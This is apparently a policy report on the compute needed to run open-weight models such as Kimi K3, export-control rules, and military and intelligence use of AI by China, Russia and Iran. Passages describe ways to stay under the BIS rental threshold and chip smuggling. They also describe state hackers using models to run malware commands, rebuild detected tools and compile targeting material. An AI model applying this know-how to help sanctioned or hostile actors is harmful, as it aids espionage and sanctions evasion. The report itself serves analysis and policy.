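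The saving at larger scales depends on how many weights each token uses. Moonshot gives 104 billion for K3. The common estimate of 50 billion is 16/896 of the total, which leaves out the parts that every token passes through. K2.6 uses about 32 billion, so the same accelerators should handle roughly three times as many tokens. The 10,000 analysts would then need about 240 B200s and the 100,000 agents about 15,000. The true saving could be smaller, because this scaling covers only calculation, not the time accelerators spend communicating.

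Using Huawei's accelerators would raise the number of chips needed. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that it takes four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia. He did not say which Nvidia chip he meant. If it was the B200, the analysts would need about 3,100 Huawei chips and the agents 200,000. The office would need only the 32 cards in SGLang's guide, because at that scale the minimum depends on memory and speed hardly matters.

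| | Office of 50 | 10,000 analysts | 100,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| K3 on B200s | 16 | 768 | 50,000 |
| K2.6 on Nvidia accelerators | 8 (H200) | 240 (B200) | 15,000 (B200) |
| K3 on Huawei accelerators | 32 | 3,100 | 200,000 |

### What compute-poor states have

Few governments publish a count of the accelerators in their country, and there is no reliable public figure for Iran or North Korea. The best general evidence is a survey of public cloud services cited in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026). Only 39 countries host public cloud data centres, and accelerators are available from those data centres in 30 of them. The United States and China together have 49 of the cloud regions that offer accelerators, and the rest of the world has 52.

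A few companies have announced what they own or plan to buy. In 2021 the Russian internet company Yandex presented three supercomputers with 3,776 Nvidia A100s between them. The A100 is two generations older than the B200 and much slower, so these machines could run K3 for only a fraction of the 49,000 analysts or 7,500 agents that the same number of B200s could serve. Yandex also needs them for its own business. The pan-African company Cassava Technologies announced in 2025 that it would install 3,000 accelerators in South Africa and later 12,000 more in Egypt, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria. If the South African accelerators were as fast as B200s, they could serve 39,000 analysts or 6,000 agents.

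So a state in this position could give its intelligence service or foreign ministry a near-frontier model if it were willing to take the accelerators away from other users, but it could not run 100,000 agents. The agents in the example need just under one million tokens of output per second. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* estimates that the world's accelerators at the end of 2025 could produce between 500 million and 20 billion tokens per second from a model like K2.6, but most of that capacity belongs to American companies.

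### Ways round the shortage

Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a smaller model released in August 2026, has 125 billion weights in its main part. *Integer-Exact Microscaling* (2026) describes running it on an Apple M5 Max, a laptop chip. A model this small can translate, summarise and search documents on hardware that nobody controls, but it lacks much of the ability that made K3 worth downloading.

Developers often shrink a model by storing its weights less precisely. Moonshot has already done this with K3, so compressing it further would save less. Going from four bits per weight to two would still leave about 0.7 terabytes and would probably make the model noticeably worse.

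Because most of the experts in a mixture-of-experts model are idle at any moment, a state can keep them in a server's main memory, which is much cheaper than accelerator memory, and use one or two accelerators for the rest of the model. For each token, the processor has to read about 50 billion expert weights, or 25 gigabytes. A server with two processors reads around 400 gigabytes per second, which limits it to 16 tokens per second shared among all users. One patient analyst could work at that speed, but it is far too slow for a ministry.

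Hyperstack ran K3 on 32 rented H100s for $64 an hour, and the model was answering questions eleven minutes after the launch. A government that rents accelerators does not need to own any, but the host's country can cut off its access, and few armed forces would put classified material on a foreign company's machines.

Gomes cites an American prosecution of a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. At a plausible price of $30,000 each, that is about 5,300 accelerators, which could hold 330 copies of K3 if all of them were H200s. Smugglers seem to have brought far more chips into China. SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have arrived there, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). The 50,000 accelerators needed to run 100,000 agents would draw about 6 percent of that power.

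### The remote access rule

American export controls were written to cover chips that cross a border, and for years Chinese companies could legally rent the same chips in Malaysia or Singapore. On 16 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, issued a rule against such rentals, which took effect three days later.

Tang (2026) reported in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* that Nvidia co-founder Jensen Huang had resigned as chief executive the week before the rule came out, after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting chips to China.

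The law firm Morrison Foerster sets out the details in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026):

- A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the data centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo. Those countries include China, Russia and Iran. It makes no difference if the customer is a subsidiary somewhere else, because the rule looks at where the ultimate parent company is based.
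- "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure of chip speed that BIS uses. That is about 760 H200s or 330 B200s. BIS adds up data centres that share work with one another.
- The rule also covers a data centre that bought its chips for other customers and later starts renting them to these ones.
- Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or stop.
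- Most buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence for the chips themselves, because BIS sees a risk that they will be passed on. Companies with American headquarters are exempt but have to be reported.

The threshold is high for fielding a downloaded model. At Lambda's rate, 330 B200s could run K3 for about 4,200 analysts or 660 agents. A Russian or Chinese ministry that rented fewer through a company would not trigger this rule, though other sanctions might stop it.

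Staying under the threshold is also easier when running a model than when training one. Training ties thousands of accelerators together in one job. Copies of a finished model do not need to communicate, so a customer could rent 300 B200s at each of several unconnected sites. BIS could object if the sites shared work, but they would not need to share any. According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis expects Chinese labs to train at home and run their models overseas, which fits this reading. It also counts $12.58 billion of cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the rule, so the rule is having some effect on the market.

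States not under an arms embargo can go on renting computing power. The rule makes it harder for Brazil or Indonesia to build a domestic stock of hardware, which could leave them more dependent on foreign clouds.

### Does publishing weights change little?

In July 2026 a senior engineer at the Chinese company Zhipu (Z.ai) told Cheung and Wang that publishing the weights of China's most advanced models changes little, because most people lack the computing power to run them on a scale that would threaten China's national security. He argued that the United States, the one actor with enough computing power, already has better models.

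The arithmetic supports the engineer's claim about quantity. Running a hundred thousand agents would take tens of thousands of accelerators, which very few states could spare. Moonshot itself ran out of capacity within days of launching K3.

But some threats need only one copy of a model. In the British and American test, K3 took over a simulated company network in one of ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens. At Lambda's rate, 16 B200s could run all ten attempts in about eight days. That would cost about $5,000, using SemiAnalysis' figure for cost of ownership. Defended networks are harder targets, but a criminal group could afford to try many times, and could attack Chinese companies as easily as American ones.

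The claim also assumes that users must own the computing power they use. Umans' *Kimi K3 from day zero* describes a hosting company that served K3 from its release day without any agreement with Moonshot. Its customers can use the model without owning an accelerator, and Moonshot has no say in who they are. Spare capacity also exists outside the United States. By Bogaart and colleagues' count, about 18 percent of the computing power added since 2022 went to countries other than the United States and China. If a government among them has accelerators but no leading model of its own, K3's weights make a large difference to what it can field.

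The engineer's company publishes its own weights, which gives it a reason to play down the risks, and the claim is only about China's security. The claim is also more convincing about the present than about the future. Gomes notes that the price of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold in the two years to October 2024. If the cost of running a model as capable as K3 falls at a similar rate, many more states will be able to afford the 100,000 agents. In the meantime, they will have to compete for accelerators. Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI estimate that the world's capacity to produce tokens is growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand appears to be growing about tenfold.

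## Llama and DeepSeek in the Chinese armed forces

China has more AI computing power than most countries, and several of its companies publish strong models, so its armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), should find it easier than most militaries to deploy a downloaded model. The PLA's use of these models is also unusually well documented, because its units advertise many of their purchases online and its researchers publish papers.

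The PLA does not seem to train leading models itself. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, by McFaul and Bresnick, notes that commercial labs, not the government, make China's most capable models. So a PLA unit that wants a good model uses weights trained by someone else. PLA researchers began with American weights and later moved mostly to Chinese ones.

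It is harder to tell how far they have got, because the public documents prove different things. From weakest to strongest, the evidence for a system can be:

1. a paper or patent, in which researchers describe something they may or may not have built
2. a prototype that somebody has demonstrated
3. a tender, in which a unit asks companies to bid, which shows that it wants the system
4. a contract with a supplier
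5. use in a unit, where soldiers or analysts work with the system as part of their job

### ChatBIT

In June 2024 six Chinese researchers published a paper about ChatBIT, a chatbot for military questions. Some worked at the Academy of Military Science, the PLA's main research body, and others at civilian universities. The paper got little attention abroad until Reuters reported on it that November, in a story Dawn ran as *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use on back of Meta’s Llama* (2024).

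The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 13B, a model with 13 billion weights that the American company Meta had published, on about 100,000 records of military dialogue. Some accounts name the first Llama instead. At two bytes per weight, a model of this size takes up 26 gigabytes and fits on a single accelerator, so computing power was not much of an obstacle.

The ChatBIT researchers claimed that it beat some models that were roughly 90 percent as capable as GPT-4. They did not explain how they measured this or say whether anyone had put ChatBIT into service. *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024) reports that it appeared to do well in demonstrations of intelligence work, situational analysis and mission support. That makes it a prototype at most. The researchers listed strategic planning and command decisions as future uses. *Artificial Eyes* (Haver,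 2025), a study for the security company Recorded Future, reports that they also warned that current language models "hallucinate", or state false things as fact, too often for direct use in intelligence work with public sources.

Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, called 100,000 records "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens used to train most models. The comparison is a little unfair, because those trillions are used in pre-training, which Meta had already done. A hundred thousand examples is a normal amount for fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on that many can teach a model to answer in the form and vocabulary that officers expect, but it adds little knowledge and would not make a small model from 2023 comparable to GPT-4.

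Meta replied that its terms forbid military use and that any use by the PLA was unauthorised. A spokesperson added that one outdated American model was irrelevant when China was investing more than a trillion dollars to overtake the United States in AI. The spokesperson is probably right about ChatBIT, but the argument would be weaker for a model near the frontier, since Meta has few ways to enforce its terms on someone who already has the weights.

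Three days after the Reuters story, Meta relaxed those terms for American defence and security agencies and their contractors. Clegg's *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI and Strengthen Global Security* (2024) announced that they could use Llama. Gizmodo called this a shift away from Meta's acceptable use policy. Meta gave the British, Canadian, Australian and New Zealand governments similar access, and offered Llama to more allies in September 2025.

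The ChatBIT paper came out five months before the American announcement. The licence's ban on military use had probably restrained American contractors, who have to comply with it, more than it restrained the PLA.

### From American weights to Chinese ones

PLA researchers kept using Llama for a while. In October 2024 the PLA's National University of Defence Technology applied to patent a system that processes satellite images using two small Llama models. Two researchers at the state aircraft maker AVIC used Llama 2 to work on jamming strategies for aircraft.

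But the move to Chinese models had already begun. Haver traces this shift at DataExa, a company that sells AI to the PLA. In October 2023 its development platform included Llama, BLOOM (from BigScience, an international research project) and the Chinese model ChatGLM. A video from the next month shows the company's intelligence chatbot running on ChatGLM, and by September 2024 DataExa was applying for a patent on fine-tuning Alibaba's Qwen for military use. That December, Geng Guotong, one of ChatBIT's researchers, filed a patent application for software that writes Chinese news briefs from English websites. The application mentions Llama alongside ChatGLM and Qwen.

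DeepSeek then released the weights of V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. The first military purchasing notices that name DeepSeek date from February 2025, only weeks later, and were for tools that use its models.

In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen Nvidia H100s, which American rules bar from China, to model radar and infrared signatures with "DeepSeek-70B" and Qwen-32B. DeepSeek's 70-billion-parameter model at that time was a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 that the company had distilled from R1. If the laboratory meant that model, it still wanted to use American weights for part of the work.

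PLA researchers also train models on the output of closed American models, a technique called distillation. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), a Reuters investigation, covers more than 80 papers and patents, many of which describe the technique. In one, researchers from PLA Unit 96941, which does military intelligence and cyber warfare, used GPT-3.5 to summarize software code, then trained a Chinese model on the summaries. The model was intended to run entirely inside military networks.

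### Counting the DeepSeek notices

Researchers have measured the PLA's interest in DeepSeek in different ways. Haver found more than 150 references by late May 2025, but that total includes notices from defence companies and repeated references to the same documents. Reuters reporters saw a dozen PLA tenders that referred to DeepSeek and one that named Qwen, according to their October 2025 report in The Jerusalem Post. Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, found dozens of separate notices over six months.

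None of these numbers is large for a military of that size. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) covers more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024, identified with keyword searches and a language model. That is about 2,250 requests every six months, of which a few dozen for DeepSeek would be around 2 percent. The comparison is rough, because the 9,000 include requests for robots and data systems that have no use for a language model. It could also understate DeepSeek's role, since a request need not name the model and secret purchases are not published.

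The notices are more useful for showing what units want. One from August 2025 was for a DeepSeek system to translate, write documents, analyse flight paths and compare images. Others were for using DeepSeek to help control groups of drones and to support propaganda and "psychological attack". In March 2025 a unit in Anhui province wanted DeepSeek in a cyber range, a closed network for practising attacks and defence, with functions for "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration".

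More came out in November 2026, when the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and another committee of the US House of Representatives published a joint report. According to IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), the committees found:

- a notice from October 2024 for Zhipu's GLM models on a military office network
- a request in January 2026 for servers to develop a command system with both Qwen and DeepSeek
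- a request in May for four model families (DeepSeek, Qwen, Moonshot's Kimi and MiniMax) to run on an internal network with no internet connection, for writing software and building agents
- a notice from July for DeepSeek or Qwen to help doctors with medical records and clinical decisions

The committees also cite a cyber range notice dated 10 July that uses the same phrases as the Anhui notice. It could be a repeat of the earlier tender or another unit's copy of the text, so the two may not be separate projects.

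The report's Republican chairmen want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work, so they have a reason to pick striking examples. But CSET and Reuters had found similar notices, so the general picture does not depend on the committees. The committees did not identify a live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek, though the report has a classified annex, so they may know more than they published.

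These notices do not show that DeepSeek or Alibaba helped the PLA, because a contractor can download the weights without telling the company. The US State Department, however, told Reuters that DeepSeek had "willingly provided" support to Chinese military and intelligence operations. For Zhipu, the committees report several visits to its Beijing headquarters, the latest in August 2026, by people associated with a PLA cyber intelligence bureau. They have "moderate confidence" that the visits point to a channel between the company and the bureau. They do not say what the visitors discussed, but it was presumably not access to the published weights, which anyone can download.

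### How far up the scale

The evidence of prototypes is stronger for DeepSeek than for ChatBIT. In February 2025 the state arms company Norinco showed the P60, a combat-support vehicle that can drive itself at 50 kilometres per hour and that, according to officials, uses DeepSeek. DeepSeek had released R1 only the month before, which left little time to test the model in the vehicle.

Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their DeepSeek system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, and that human planners would need 48 hours. Reuters could not verify this. The human figure implies one scenario every 17 seconds, which no planning staff could manage, so the comparison is of little use to a commander.

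Cheung and Lau found that private companies had won most of the PLA's orders for DeepSeek tools. One of the largest winners was Shanxi 100 Trust, which supplies servers with Huawei chips. Across military AI as a whole, however, CSET found that state-owned companies and research institutions with long ties to the PLA still led in 2023 and 2024.

The best public evidence of military use comes from TRS, a Chinese data company that makes a model for analysing public sources. Haver reports that TRS based the model on DeepSeek and listed "multiple defense departments", the PLA's National Defence University and the National University of Defence Technology among its customers. This is TRS's own account, and the two customers it names are universities.

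| Step | Strongest public evidence | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Paper or patent | Unit 96941's model trained on code summaries | Whether the unit uses it |
| Prototype | Norinco's P60 vehicle | What DeepSeek does in it, and how well |
| Tender | Four model families for an isolated network | Whether the PLA bought the system |
| Contract | Orders for DeepSeek tools, mostly won by private companies | Whether the tools worked |
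| Use in a unit | TRS's list of military customers | Who uses the model, and for what |

The evidence is strong up to the tender stage, fair for contracts and thin for use. The PLA may use these models more than the evidence shows, because a military has good reason to publish what it wants to buy from new suppliers and to hide what it already relies on.

### Why the weights suit classified work

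Unit 96941's researchers wrote that models run by outside companies were unsuitable for classified information. To use a closed model over the internet, a unit has to send its documents to someone else's computers. A unit that has the weights can run the model on a server in an isolated network, so every question and answer stays inside that network. It can also fine-tune the model on secret documents without showing them to the developer.

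Cheung and Wang also raise the issue of control. If Chinese agencies relied on foreign closed models, data would leave the country, officials could not inspect the system, and the owner could end the service at any time. A Chinese closed model solves the first two problems, but its owner could still cut off access.

This last risk is probably small for the PLA, since Beijing has many ways to make a Chinese company keep serving its army. It is much larger for militaries that depend on foreign suppliers, such as Russia's and Iran's.

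The US military uses open models for some of the same reasons. Engadget's *Meta opens its Llama AI models to government agencies for national security* reports that Amazon and Microsoft host Llama on secure clouds for sensitive government data. Oracle has adapted it to summarise aircraft maintenance documents, and Lockheed Martin uses it to write code, according to Fortune (2024). The contractor Scale AI fine-tuned Llama 3 into "Defense Llama" for planning operations and analysing an adversary's weak points.

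But American forces have another way to get a model onto a secure network. *Big AI Pursues Military Contracts* describes how Anthropic made its closed Claude models available to defence and intelligence agencies through the data company Palantir, on Amazon's servers. A military can use the best closed models with secret data if its own country's labs are willing to do this, though the labs may still be able to withdraw.

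### What slowed adoption

R1's weights were free, and the PLA was issuing tenders within weeks of the model's release. Yet almost two years later there was no public sign of DeepSeek in a live operation. Secrecy may explain some of that. The rest has to do with what scholars of military innovation call adoption capacity, and PLA researchers have written about several of the adoption problems.

Data is the most basic obstacle. Researchers at the Academy of Military Science complained in 2023 that there was too little text on defence technology to train specialised models, and that state secrets were difficult to use for training. A model learns a military's habits from its plans, reports and intercepts, but units keep these in separate systems with separate clearances. Preparing the data also takes considerable work. A Norinco research institute's patent for adapting ChatGLM calls for staff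 to turn intelligence from five kinds of source into nine datasets, and for military specialists to filter, correct and update the examples.

Secure networks protect that data but require more hardware, because each isolated network needs its own copy of the model, however few people use it. Somebody also has to carry in every update by hand. The PLA has to choose between Nvidia's chips, which are better but hard to get, and Huawei's. Reuters found 35 recent patent applications from the National University of Defence Technology and sanctioned Chinese universities that cited Nvidia's A100, and 15 that cited Huawei's Ascend.

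Many PLA writers do not trust the outputs. Some at the Army Artillery and Air Defence Academy reported that V3 sometimes gave unstable or dangerous tactical advice, such as assigning targets too aggressively. Defence institutes found that response times varied and results were hard to reproduce on a poor network, and they thought the tests had used too few cases to prove much. Others worried about data leaks and about tampering with software that anyone can inspect. These objections matter far more for choosing targets than for translating documents, where a person can check the result, so the models will probably spread first in office work.

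It is less clear whether officers have the training to use such systems well. Probasco and colleagues write that the PLA sees AI decision aids as a way to compensate for perceived weaknesses in its officer corps. This is an awkward reason to adopt them, because an officer who struggles to judge a plan will also struggle to notice when the model's plan is bad.

Some of the PLA's technical writing is confused too, if Cheung and Lau summarise it correctly. The artillery academy's experts describe V3 as more compact than R1, although DeepSeek built R1 from V3 and both have 671 billion weights. Another article proposes DeepSeek for drones on the grounds that it is small. Even at half a byte per weight, the full model takes up about 335 gigabytes, more than two H200s can hold. Only the small distilled versions could run on a drone, and they are much less capable.

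Procurement is quick by military standards but scattered. Most of the requests that Probasco and colleagues read had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suits experiments better than equipping a whole force. Open models usually trail the closed frontier by four to seven months, so a unit that orders a system the day its model is released and waits three to six months for delivery will be seven to thirteen months behind the frontier when the system arrives.

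Haver warns that companies selling these tools have a reason to exaggerate what the tools can do, and a buyer without its own experts may not discover any exaggeration until after delivery. In February 2026 the PLA barred 100 Trust from its contracts for a year for submitting falsified bidding documents, according to *The Private Firms Powering China's Military AI Push* (2026).

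## Russia and Iran as users of other countries' models

Russia and Iran both use foreign models, but the publicly documented cases mostly involve small models, or large ones running on an American company's computers. Open-weight models ought to help these two countries more than they help China, whose armed forces can choose among several strong domestic models. Russia and Iran have no domestic model near the frontier and far fewer accelerators than China, and American sanctions stop them from openly buying more.

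### Russia's computing power

Russia does not publish a count of its accelerators, so the evidence comes from individual companies. The most useful figure is still the 3,776 A100s that Yandex presented in 2021. According to the cloud company immers.cloud, Yandex trained its 2022 model YaLM-100B on 800 A100s for 65 days. An A100 performs at most 312 trillion calculations per second in the usual format for training, so the run took no more than 1.4 × 10²⁴ calculations. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took four times as many and GPT-5 took 47 times as many.

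Running together at 40 percent of top speed, a reasonable assumption for a large training run, all 3,776 A100s could perform about 3.7 × 10²⁴ calculations in three months, nearly two-thirds of what it took to train K2.5. Yandex might therefore manage a run of roughly that class if it used the machines for nothing else, but it would also need computing power for the experiments beforehand. The chip count is five years old and leaves out Sber, the state-controlled bank, which trains large models of its own.

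### T-Bank's models began as Qwen

T-Bank, a Russian online bank, started from someone else's weights and said so. Its technology arm built its first large model on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, according to the model's own page, T-Tech's *T-pro-it-1.0*. The successor started from Qwen3-32B, which has 32 billion weights. T-Tech's *T-pro 2.0* (2025) describes how the company adapted it:

- It replaced 34,000 rarely used entries in Qwen's vocabulary with Cyrillic ones. An average word in eight languages written in Cyrillic then took 2.71 tokens instead of 3.63, which makes the same text about a quarter cheaper to process.
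- It trained the model on another 40 billion tokens, about half of them Russian. A larger Qwen model rewrote all the answers in this material.
- It fine-tuned the model on about 500,000 examples. Most of the answers came from the larger Qwen or from DeepSeek-V3.
- It had the model answer each of 100,000 questions 16 times, and trained it to prefer its best answer to its worst. A scoring model picked the answers, and T-Tech had built that from Qwen3-32B as well.

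A common rule of thumb gives the cost of training a model on text:

calculations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

For T-Bank's 40 billion tokens, that comes to 7.7 × 10²¹ operations. Yandex trained its small YandexGPT 5 Lite from scratch. That model has 8 billion weights and learned from 15 trillion tokens, according to Featherless' *YandexGPT-5-Lite-8B-pretrain* (2025), so the same calculation gives 7.2 × 10²³ operations. T-Bank therefore used about 1 percent as much computation on this stage and got a model four times the size. Generating the answers and the later fine-tuning took more computation, but probably not enough to change the comparison much.

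The test scores suggest that T-Bank's extra training improved the model's Russian, and that its reasoning ability was already there when T-Bank downloaded it. On MERA, a collection of Russian-language tests, T-pro 2.0 scored 0.66 and the original Qwen3-32B scored 0.58. On olympiad mathematics the two were almost level, at 0.54 and 0.53, and Qwen was slightly ahead on a Russian translation of the science test GPQA.

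T-Bank's T-pro 2.0 also did far better at olympiad mathematics than its Russian rivals. YandexGPT 5 Pro scored 0.13 and Sber's GigaChat 2 Max 0.14. The comparison favors T-pro because it worked through each problem at length before answering. GPT-4o, which answers immediately, scored only 0.11. The gap was much smaller on a broad test of knowledge, where T-pro scored 0.70, GigaChat 0.65 and YandexGPT 0.60.

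T-Tech ran its public demonstration of T-pro 2.0 on a single Nvidia H100, which could serve about 20 people at a time. A Russian agency that wanted a competent Russian-language assistant would need very little hardware.

### Yandex and Sber

Yandex trained YandexGPT 5 Lite itself, and T-Tech, a competitor, also describes the model as fully pre-trained and not an adaptation. The origin of the larger YandexGPT 5 Pro is harder to establish. *Yandex Submission to the WMT25 General Machine Translation Task* (Karpachev, Enikeeva et al., 2025) calls YandexGPT an "in-house" model, but that could also describe a model Yandex developed from someone else's weights. *GigaChat Family* (2025), by researchers at Sber, another rival, says Yandex is not open about its training methods. Neither paper settles whether the Pro model started from Qwen.

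Sber makes the clearest claim to independence from foreign models. It published two GigaChat 3 models in November 2025 (Business Report, *Europe’s largest open-source AI release*, 2025), and its *GigaChat 3 Ultra & Lightning* states that the company trained them "without relying on foreign base weights". Sber's 2026 flagship, GigaChat 3.5 Ultra, has 432 billion weights.

Evidence beyond Sber's word supports its claim to have trained GigaChat 3.5 from scratch. Weights generally fit only the architecture they were trained in, and GigaChat 3.5 combines two ways of handling earlier text in an arrangement that Sber designed. Sber also published the base model and snapshots from partway through training, which outsiders can inspect. Sber did borrow one of the two methods, the compact memory technique that DeepSeek invented and published. A company that trains from scratch can also still use text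 that foreign models wrote.

Sber's *GigaChat 3.5 Ultra* reports that, in the company's own tests, GigaChat 3.5 performed about as well as DeepSeek V3.2, an open model from late 2025, averaging 60.1 to DeepSeek's 61.0. The two were close at repairing software. GigaChat did better on MERA (67 against 62) but much worse on Terminal-Bench 2 (13 against 29), which tests agents working at the command line.

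| Model | Starting point | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| T-pro 1.0 and 2.0 (T-Bank) | Qwen 2.5 and Qwen3-32B | The developer says so and describes the steps |
| YandexGPT 5 Lite | Trained from scratch | Published weights, and a rival's description |
| YandexGPT 5 Pro | Unclear | Yandex calls it "in-house" |
| GigaChat 3 and 3.5 (Sber) | Trained from scratch | The developer's statement, its own architecture and published snapshots |

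Chinese companies have since published much stronger models than V3.2. A Moscow ministry that wanted the most capable assistant, and had the accelerators to run it, would do better to download Kimi K3.1 Pro than to use anything Russian companies have trained. Sber's work is more useful as insurance, because Russia would still have people who know how to train a large model if Chinese companies stopped publishing theirs.

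### Russian spies and rented models

In July 2025 CERT-UA, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, described malware called LAMEHUG that hackers had emailed to Ukrainian government bodies. CERT-UA attributed it, with moderate confidence, to APT28, a group that Western governments link to Russian military intelligence. The malware sent short written requests to a 32-billion-weight Qwen coding model and ran the commands the model returned. The model ran on Hugging Face's online service rather than on the infected computer.

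Russian hackers used a Chinese company's weights on an American company's servers, so they needed no accelerators of their own. Even at the prices Moonshot charges for K3, a request with a thousand input tokens and a thousand output tokens costs less than two cents. The host can cut off such a user, but other companies can offer the same model.

It is unclear whether LAMEHUG gained much from using a model, since a programmer could have written the commands in advance. It looks more like a trial of the idea than a new ability.

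A second Russian group got much more from a rented model. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an espionage operation that used Claude for much of its work. Anthropic says its findings fit public reporting that links the operators to Midnight Blizzard, which the American and British governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The operators targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Claude helped them research targets, rebuild tools that security products had detected, and sort hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. People mostly stepped in to adjust its instructions. The operators also stole the complete software kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days reverse-engineering it.

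This is stronger evidence that AI changed an operation, but the model involved was closed. The group could have downloaded an open model and worked unobserved. It used Claude instead, presumably because Claude was better or easier to run, and Anthropic was able to monitor the group and cut off its access.

### Models small enough for a drone

In June 2025 Ukrainian air defence units brought down a modified Shahed, an Iranian-designed attack drone that Russia now builds itself. Ukraine's military intelligence took it apart and found a thermal camera and an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer sold for robots and cameras. According to Recorded Future's *AI Has Enhanced Iran’s Asymmetric Playbook During the 2026 Conflict* (2026), this equipment let the drone identify a target and steer towards it at the end of its flight without satellite navigation.

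Recorded Future does not name the vision model, but developers have published many that would suit the job. YOLO, the best-known family of open object-detection models, includes versions with about 3 million and about 70 million weights, and an engineer can fine-tune one on pictures of vehicles. Kimi K3 has 40,000 times as many weights as the larger version. It needs about 1,560 gigabytes of memory, and a Jetson Orin has between 4 and 64, so no model near the frontier could fit on the drone.

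The drone therefore needs almost no inference compute, so export controls based on data-centre performance barely affect it. Sanctions on the boards matter more, but the wreckage shows that Russia has been evading them. The drone's advantage is that it still works when jamming has cut its signals, and a small model that recognises a truck is enough for that.

How widely Russia uses such drones is uncertain. Recorded Future acknowledges that some Russian work on AI in drones may still be an ambition, with no fully autonomous systems in the field. In April 2026 a Ukrainian air force officer, Colonel Yuriy Cherevashenko, said that Russia was also using AI to plan new routes for its drones. He did not identify the software, and route planning does not necessarily require a language model.

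### The claim that Iran used Chinese AI in its weapons

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran answered with missiles and drones. On 16 April the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, published *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* by Yusuf Mahmood (2026), which calls for measures against Chinese theft of American AI. Mahmood writes that Iran had attacked American troops that month with "weapons systems powered by Chinese AI made with stolen U.S. technology". If true, this would be the clearest case of a sanctioned state using another country's model against a stronger power.

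The only source given is "Cadell et al., 2026". Cate Cadell is a Washington Post reporter, and the citation very probably refers to a Post story of 4 April, which The Philadelphia Inquirer also ran as *Chinese firms market Iran war intelligence ‘exposing’ U.S. forces* (2026). It describes Chinese companies that use AI to analyse satellite pictures and signals from aircraft and ships, then advertise their findings about American forces. One of them, MizarVision, posted counts of aircraft at bases in Israel, Saudi Arabia and Qatar shortly before the war.

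| Part of the claim | What the Post story reports |
|---|---|
| Weapons ran on Chinese AI | Companies sold and posted intelligence. The story mentions no Iranian weapon with AI in it |
| Iran used it | MizarVision does not name its customers, and American officials disagreed about whether adversaries were making real use of such tools |
| The AI came from stolen American technology | Nothing. Some of the satellite pictures appear to have come from Western companies, but pictures are not models |

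The theft allegations that Mahmood discusses elsewhere in the paper are mostly about language models, such as DeepSeek's. Nobody has publicly connected the allegations to MizarVision's image analysis.

A weaker version of the claim may be true. Recorded Future cites an Australian Broadcasting Corporation report that Iran's Revolutionary Guards may have used MizarVision's pictures to find American and allied sites in the Gulf. The pictures were posted publicly on social media, so Iranian officers could have seen them without any deal with the company. Iran would then have used the output of Chinese AI to choose targets, while the model stayed in China.

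There is little battlefield evidence that Iran has used AI. Between 28 February and 1 June, no published examination of a downed Iranian drone identified AI components like those the Ukrainians had found. Before the war, Iranian officials had boasted of AI in four types of missile and an air-to-ground bomb, but they did not mention it when announcing missile strikes during the war. The commander who had made most of the boasts died in an Israeli strike in March, which might partly explain why. Recorded Future concludes that nobody has independently confirmed that Iran used AI on the battlefield, though it notes that wreckage might not reveal AI and that both sides might keep its use secret.

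Russia is Iran's better-documented supplier. *Russia and Iran deepen weapons partnership amid wars in Ukraine, Middle East* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that Moscow has begun sending Iran upgraded munitions, along with satellite imagery and targeting data that Iran has used against American forces. An American defence official has raised the possibility that the drones Russia sends include versions that use AI to fly without a signal. If investigators find AI in an Iranian weapon, it may well be a small vision model on an American board, installed in a Russian factory.

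### What Iranian operators used

The evidence that Iran uses AI is much stronger outside combat, and most of it involves American models. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had shut down an Iran-linked account that used Claude to gather public information on American naval forces. The operators compiled what they called "targeting handbooks", according to IANS's *Iran‑linked operators used Claude AI to target US naval bases* (2026). Anthropic could not tell whether Iran had used the results in any military operation.

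Recorded Future lists similar cases. A hacking group linked to Iran used Google's Gemini to write and correct malicious software, and another used ChatGPT to research industrial control equipment. An attack on a vehicle-tracking company in April 2026 used a script the hackers had refined with ChatGPT. In these cases AI sped up methods the groups already had but did not make up for missing skill. The security company HarfangLab examined a campaign against Iranian activists that showed many traces of AI-written code, and found that the attackers had put it together hastily and without much technical understanding.

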